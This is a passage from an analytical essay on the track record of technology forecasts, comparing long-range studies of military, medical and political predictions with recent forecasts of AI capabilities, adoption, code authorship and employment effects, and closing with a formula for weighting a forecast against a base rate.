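Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so a method may seem more accurate only because it was used on subjects that are easier to predict. Forecasters can extend a trend only where someone has measured one, and things that change steadily enough to have good data are easier to predict by any method. Open Philanthropy says more generally that very few studies can show why one set of forecasts was more accurate than another.

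The window around the predicted year can also cause correct forecasts to be marked wrong. Open Philanthropy noticed this in the follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned from Mullins, which read every forecast as a claim that an event would *first* happen in about a certain year. A 1970 forecast that a machine would be in use by 2000 was right in the ordinary sense if the machine arrived in 1985, but it fails under the 30 percent rule because 1985 is six years before the window begins.

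### Long horizons with high scores

Some collections of forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead have scored much better than the eleven-year forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, covers 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020. They came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a policy book, an army project and a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts in 2018, with at least four assessing each one. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

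Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by whether the technology was ready. They counted a forecast as entirely true if somebody in any developed country had built a complete system that passed its tests, put one on sale, or tried one in the field, even if no army had bought it in quantity. They wanted to judge the technology separately from politics, because armies often wait for a war before they adopt new weapons. This standard is sensible for people who fund research, but it leaves out most of what makes adoption and its effects hard to predict.

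They also reported that 89 percent of the forecasts had named a promising direction for research. That figure is separate from the average of 0.76 and is much weaker evidence of foresight, since a forecast of a weapon can count even if engineers are still struggling to build it.

Other choices probably raised the average as well. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also included nearly opposite forecasts, such as one that electromagnetic guns would operate on aircraft and another that they would not be available on aircraft or vehicles. About half of the forecasts in such pairs will be right whatever happens. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti ignored the caution in forecasts. If a source had written that a weapon was possible provided that research went well, they recorded a forecast that the weapon would exist.

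Another long-range study tested predictions about institutions more than machines. In 1981 a Delphi panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente checked the predictions 30 years later and found that 13, or 72 percent, were right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. But chance is a low standard, and with only 18 predictions the panel's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from under 50 to 90 percent.

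Japan's government has run much larger Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, asking experts when hundreds of developments in science and technology will happen. About two decades after the first survey, officials judged that nearly two-thirds of the developments it covered had happened at least partly, but less than a third fully. Later surveys asked separately when a technology would work and when society would use it, which should make the results more useful for comparing capability with adoption.

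TechCast, an American project, forecasts only adoption. Its experts estimate the year when 30 percent of potential users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. Its founder, William Halal, reported that ten-year forecasts had typically missed by up to one year in one direction and three in the other. Those errors are far smaller than the ones in adoption forecasts for the Picturephone or driverless cars, but the project was checking its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts whether a technology had reached 30 percent.

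### Politics over 25 years

Tetlock's studies of political forecasts avoid many of these problems, and his forecasters gave probabilities. Most of his early results covered horizons of up to five years. Open Philanthropy points out that expert accuracy in these results fell towards chance but did not reach it, and that the drop was smaller than people often suggest when they cite the results as proof that accuracy falls to chance after five years.

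In a later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. Ordinary participants did about as well as chance when they answered a little over a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did at four months. Asimov and Kahn, however, were predicting much further ahead than a year.

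Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They chose two subjects that change slowly, namely whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

How quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens depends partly on how fast the subject of the forecast changes. If a country's borders have a 1 percent chance of changing each year, a forecast of no change has a 99 percent chance of being right after one year and a 78 percent chance after 25. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the forecast's chance of being right falls from 90 percent after one year to 7 percent after 25. A long horizon therefore reduces accuracy much less for a slow-moving total such as population than for the market share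 of a new device.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Averaging the results of all these studies would produce a number that describes no real group of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result | Social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in general | Up to 10 years | Event close to the predicted year | About 38% | Not separated |
| Technology in general | 11 to 20 years | Event close to the predicted year | 14% | Not separated |
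| Military technology | 20 to 30 years | A working system existed | 0.76 on average | None |
| Mental health care | 30 years | Happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% | Changes in care, whatever the cause |
| Japan's first Delphi survey | Up to 30 years | Came about at least partly | Nearly two-thirds | Few |
| Three science fiction writers | 30 years or more | Clearly right, leaving out near misses | 32 to 47% | Yes, with the economy |

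The studies behind the 14 percent and 0.76 figures measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that their findings conflict on whether people can forecast 20 years ahead. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that armies would have a precision-guided mortar shell by 2020, and one passed its tests in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as a success, but it would fail under the rule Fye and colleagues used, which required the shell to arrive between about 2012 and 2027.

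Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because every forecast is judged by the same rule. They suggest that accuracy falls as the horizon grows, though at very different rates, and that measured trends help most with timing. Apart from Tetlock's forecasters, hardly anyone in these studies gave a probability, so we can't check whether those who sounded more confident were right more often. Only Arb separately counted more than a few predictions about the economy and culture, and its figures come from three men who wrote mostly about space.

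## Forecasts about AI's social effects that have come due

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are easier to test than most older technology forecasts because many forecasters gave probabilities and set deadlines only a few years away. Enough of those deadlines have passed to check whether two patterns from earlier technologies also hold for AI. Forecasters predicted the capabilities of those technologies more accurately than their effects on society, and they expected people to adopt them sooner than they did.

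### What AI researchers expected machines to do

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of a 2016 survey on when AI would first be able to do 32 specific things. The respondents were 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those invited. As a group, they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 20 of the 32 things by 2026.

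Machines have clearly reached at least 12 of those 20, roughly the number expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But the researchers misjudged which milestones would come first. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in about 2026, and it could do so by early 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots were still much slower in 2025. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

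Researchers did not move their dates much earlier until after ChatGPT appeared. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), those who answered a similar survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, still expected the history essay to be years away. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare that survey with one from late 2023. In a little over a year, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. The year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

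Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a test of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it reached 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that superforecasters were the furthest off in Steinhardt's contests, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts were. Both say everyone's forecasts were too low.

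A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

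| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives a 2.3 percent chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But all four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the specialists' was 600,000.

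The most striking case of progress coming faster than forecast is recent. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the median answer as 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required the AI to work independently. Their median answer was December 2035.

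OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

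Neither question has a formal answer yet. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, gave a 40 percent chance for 2030 but only 2 percent for 2027, mainly because he had noticed this rule.

Forecasters have since become more accurate about capabilities, at least when predicting one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

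| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
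| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five test scores were fairly close, and those that were clearly wrong were more often too low. The group did much worse on the last two rows, on money and public opinion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions. The forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030, so their success is weak evidence of how well a typical expert would have done.

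Even the newer forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

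### How quickly people and companies took it up

Forecasts of how many people would use picture telephones or driverless cars were far too high. Forecasts for AI have been closer, and some were too low.

In 2023 the market research company eMarketer predicted that 77.8 million Americans would use generative AI in 2024. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024 and found that about 40 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used it, or roughly 80 million, so use reached about the predicted level in the predicted year.

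The revenue forecast in the table was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling even that would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it also rises when existing customers use the product more.

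In February 2024, 5.4 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and 6.6 percent expected to do so by the autumn. About 6 percent did, so the forecast was slightly too high.

In October 2023 the research company Gartner predicted that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or applications by 2026. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 79 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025 to cover AI in any part of a business, only about 17 percent of American firms said they used it. McKinsey's respondents mostly work at larger companies, while the Bureau also counts small businesses such as shops and builders. Gartner's forecast looks right for large companies, which is what "enterprises" usually means,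 but far too high for businesses in general.

### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast how far programmers would hand over their work to AI, a question that lies between adoption and social effect. According to the transcript from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he thought that "in three to six months" the world would be "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote nearly all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that while this remained the case, AI would make people more productive.

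News reports dropped some of the caution. A caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) replaced "may" with a definite statement that AI would be writing all code in a year. The article described this as a prediction that could kill thousands of jobs.

The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was due by September 2025. It did not come true by then, or by September 2026, the cutoff for counting it as late. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, respondents estimated that AI agents had written about 47 percent of their code in full. That is probably a little high, because the average shares for agents, people with AI help, and people alone add up to 112 percent. Only about 22 percent of the developers left more than 80 percent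 of their code to agents.

Company data supports the same conclusion. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, asks developers every quarter how much of their code AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports a share of about 30 percent for the first quarter of 2026, when the twelve-month date fell due. But DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts the average at 51.9 percent in the second quarter, up from 27.4 percent. Amodei's forecast was right about the direction of change, and the change was fast once it began.

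A much lower figure comes from open-source software. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that programmers declared help from AI in 0.5 percent of changes to widely used packages in August 2025 and 5.3 percent in July 2026. These figures are minimums, because programmers don't have to declare that they used AI.

Amodei later defended the forecast as "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. About seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote 90 percent of the finished code in a minority of teams and about half across the company. The company-wide share would be closer to 90 percent if it included scripts that people ran once and threw away. A year after the forecast, the technology blog Daring Fireball judged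 it more kindly in *Claim Chowder* (2026), finding it wrong mainly because it was too simple.

Even a correct figure for the share of code written by AI would not measure the effect on programmers. DX found that the typical change to a program grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, and AI tends to write longer code. If programmers gave half of their tasks to an agent that wrote 160 lines where a person would have written 100, AI would write 62 percent of the lines (160 of every 260) while doing half of the tasks. AI could therefore write 90 percent of a company's code without the company needing 90 percent fewer programmers.

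### Elections, schools and outsourced programmers

Other people made dated predictions about AI's effects on politics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in June 2023 that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI fakes. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum wrote that over the next two years false information "could seriously destabilize the real and perceived legitimacy of newly elected governments".

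Two days before New Hampshire's primary election, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI content that spread widely during the British, French and European elections, and no evidence that any of them changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election in December 2024, but the authorities mainly blamed a coordinated campaign on TikTok rather than fake media.

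Schmidt's prediction was therefore wrong on any ordinary reading of "a mess". The Forum's statement is harder to score because the Forum said only that something could happen. People may also have made the warnings less accurate by acting on them. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American presidential candidates in the month before the vote, and many US states passed laws against political fakes. These measures probably explain only part of the result, because people could still make fakes with other tools without such limits.

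Academia responded to generative AI much faster than the writer Stephen Marche predicted. In December 2022 he estimated in The Atlantic that "it will take 10 years for academia to face this new reality". He allowed two years for students to work out how to use the technology, three more for professors to notice, and five for administrators to decide what to do. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks, and universities were rewriting their rules within months. In a British survey in early 2025, 88 percent of undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work.

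In April 2023 Bill Gates predicted that within 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide" and give feedback on writing. He was right about the timing. Such tools were on sale well before October 2024, and 60 percent of American teachers in a Gallup survey said they had used AI for their work in the 2024–25 school year. CNBC, however, reported in a headline that Gates had predicted chatbots would teach children to read within 18 months. That did not happen, and American reading scores fell slightly between 2022 and 2024.

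Gates was right about the technology and its use, but that was not enough to predict how it would affect pupils' learning. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, those who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than classmates without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

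The clearest failure was a July 2023 prediction by Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, that outsourced programmers in India up to mid-level would be "gone in the next year or two". India's technology industry employed about 5.4 million people in 2023 and 5.8 million in 2025, according to its trade association. Those totals include managers and support staff, and some companies have cut jobs, but millions of programmers did not lose their work.

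### Entry-level jobs since 2022

Amodei's best-known prediction about employment is open until May 2030. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment was between 4 and 5 percent in early 2026, and about nine million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 10 percent.

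The strongest evidence that employment has begun to change comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford University, tracked millions of American workers using data from the payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after the economists adjusted for changes affecting each company as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

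Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University found a similar pattern by comparing companies. Those that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI later employed fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

Studies of wider groups have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than about 2 percent on either. The Budget Lab at Yale University found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that this change had begun before ChatGPT. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in early 2026, more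 than 80 percent said AI had not affected their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that it had become harder for young people to get hired into exposed occupations.

These results can all be true. If young workers in the most exposed occupations held 2 percent of all jobs, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove about 0.3 percent of jobs. That is too small to notice in a national total, especially if older workers gain some of those jobs. The Danish study also covers a country where employers and unions may adjust more slowly.

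The dispute is mostly over what caused the fall in hiring. Interest rates began to rise sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists found the same pattern when they excluded technology companies, which counts against the overhiring explanation. But some exposed occupations were weakening before ChatGPT's release, when AI can't have been responsible. The mixed American and British results on exposure scores also leave the cause uncertain.

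Experts do not expect hiring of beginners to recover quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its present low level, and some named AI as a cause. This is consistent with a poor market for graduates that never becomes mass unemployment, so Amodei's prediction could prove right about entry-level jobs but wrong about overall unemployment.

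### Whether older technologies are the right comparison

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases to compare it with. Cars, telephones and office computers are the obvious candidates, and forecasts of their effects usually came true late or not at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations, laws and habits limit how fast a technology spreads, whatever it can do in a laboratory. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, because companies must expand city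 by city and satisfy one regulator after another. The median forecast among experts was 7.3 percent.

Some evidence from programming supports this view. JetBrains found that 32 to 35 percent of developers in China, Japan and South Korea left more than 80 percent of their code to AI agents, compared with about 16 percent in Europe and Britain. Developers in most of these places can buy similar tools, so something other than the tools' capability must explain much of the difference. Demand also matters, as it did when hospitals kept hiring radiologists after software could read scans.

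The opposing argument is that AI differs from earlier technologies in three ways. It improves faster, so a company that rejects it one year may find that it works the next. It spreads through phones and computers that people already own, whereas motorists needed roads and the first telephone users needed wires. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in less than three years. AI agents can also help a company adopt AI by writing the software that connects its old records to a new system, or by teaching staff to use that system.

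The last difference matters most, because it would shorten the delay that the comparison depends on, but it also has the least evidence. The near doubling of AI's share of code in three months shows that habits can change quickly, but programming is an unusually easy case. A programmer can test the result at once, needs no licence, and often chooses the tools. A hospital or a court can't change its procedures just because an agent has written the software.

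The pace of recent AI progress is a better guide than the older record to whether a model will be able to do a task, and the adoption of recent software is a better guide than the adoption of the car to how fast people will try it. But whether a legislature will change a law, or whether employers will need fewer people in total, still depends mostly on processes that AI has not yet been shown to speed up. The older record remains the best available guide to those processes.

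### Whether more careful forecasts deserve more trust

Karnofsky gives a different reason not to judge AI forecasts by old futurism. Asimov and the other science fiction writers whose predictions Arb Research scored gave no probabilities and seldom explained their reasoning. Forecasts about advanced AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. The forecasters state how uncertain they are, and many have practised calibration. Karnofsky argues that if casual guesses did tolerably well, these forecasts should do better.

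One reader replied that the extra care might make forecasts worse. The reader argued that researchers at respected institutions want their work to look respectable, so they open with official definitions and cite official reports even when their real reasoning depends on neither. Others answered that this bias seemed small, and that the science fiction writers had a stronger one because they were paid to entertain. Another objection is that Karnofsky's own predictions, such as an explosion of scientific progress, are far more dramatic than most of those Arb scored.

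Surveys of AI researchers give some support to the sceptical reply. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every *occupation*. These are nearly the same event, but the researchers' even-chance date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The answers about tasks also depended on the form of the question. People who named a year for a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The survey was large and careful and measured these opinions precisely, but the opinions changed too much with the question to be a precise forecast.

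Careful researchers can also misreport what they measured. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them to predict what share of the panel would say that this scenario had best matched events. Comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its account after a reader pointed out the difference.

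The 2022 tournament provides the best direct evidence on how much care improves forecasts. Its specialists and superforecasters spent far more effort on their answers than an ordinary respondent would, and they clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks. Karnofsky is probably right that careful forecasts beat careless ones. Writing down a probability also lets others discover a mistake, but it does not make a forecast more accurate than extending the past trend.

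### Combining a forecast with a base rate

Someone who has both a forecast and a base rate can combine them in a weighted average:

final estimate = w × forecast + (1 − w) × base rate

The weight, w, runs from 0, which ignores the forecast, to 1, which ignores the base rate. Suppose that an expert gives a 70 percent chance that AI will reduce employment in some occupation by a named year, and that 30 percent of similar predictions have come true. With w = 0.4, the estimate is

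0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46,

or 46 percent. A reader who trusted the expert more and set w at 0.8 would get 62 percent, and one who set it at 0.2 would get 38 percent.

Ideally, the weight w comes from the forecaster's own record. If the base rate for a type of event was 30 percent, and the events to which this expert gave a 70 percent chance happened 46 percent of the time, then the forecasts were 40 points above the base rate and the actual frequency was 16 points above it. The weight is therefore 16/40, or 0.4. Few forecasters have made enough scored predictions for this calculation, so most people will have to choose a weight by judgment.

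A good record on the same kind of question should raise w. Being right about test scores is a much stronger reason to trust a person's next forecast of test scores than to trust their forecast of unemployment. A short deadline, precise wording, a measured trend, the combination of many people's independent answers, and a poor match between the new case and the old ones should also raise w. For example, if AI agents took over the work of installing AI, a base rate drawn from electric motors should get less weight.

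The weight w given to a forecast should be lower when many steps separate the technology from the predicted effect, because a forecaster who understands the technology may know little about the later steps. It should also be lower when the forecaster has a financial interest in the outcome. Amodei knows more than almost anyone about what Claude will soon be able to do, but his company benefits when people believe that AI is advancing quickly. Forecasters who never admit a miss also deserve less weight than those who do.

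The formula can mislead in two ways. If the expert started from the 30 percent and adjusted it upward, averaging the answer with 30 percent counts the base rate twice, so w should be higher. The result also always lies between the two numbers, so averaging can't help when both are wrong in the same direction. For example, the specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics by 2025. A base rate taken from earlier years, when no AI had won one, would have been even lower, so any average of the two would have been below 9 percent.
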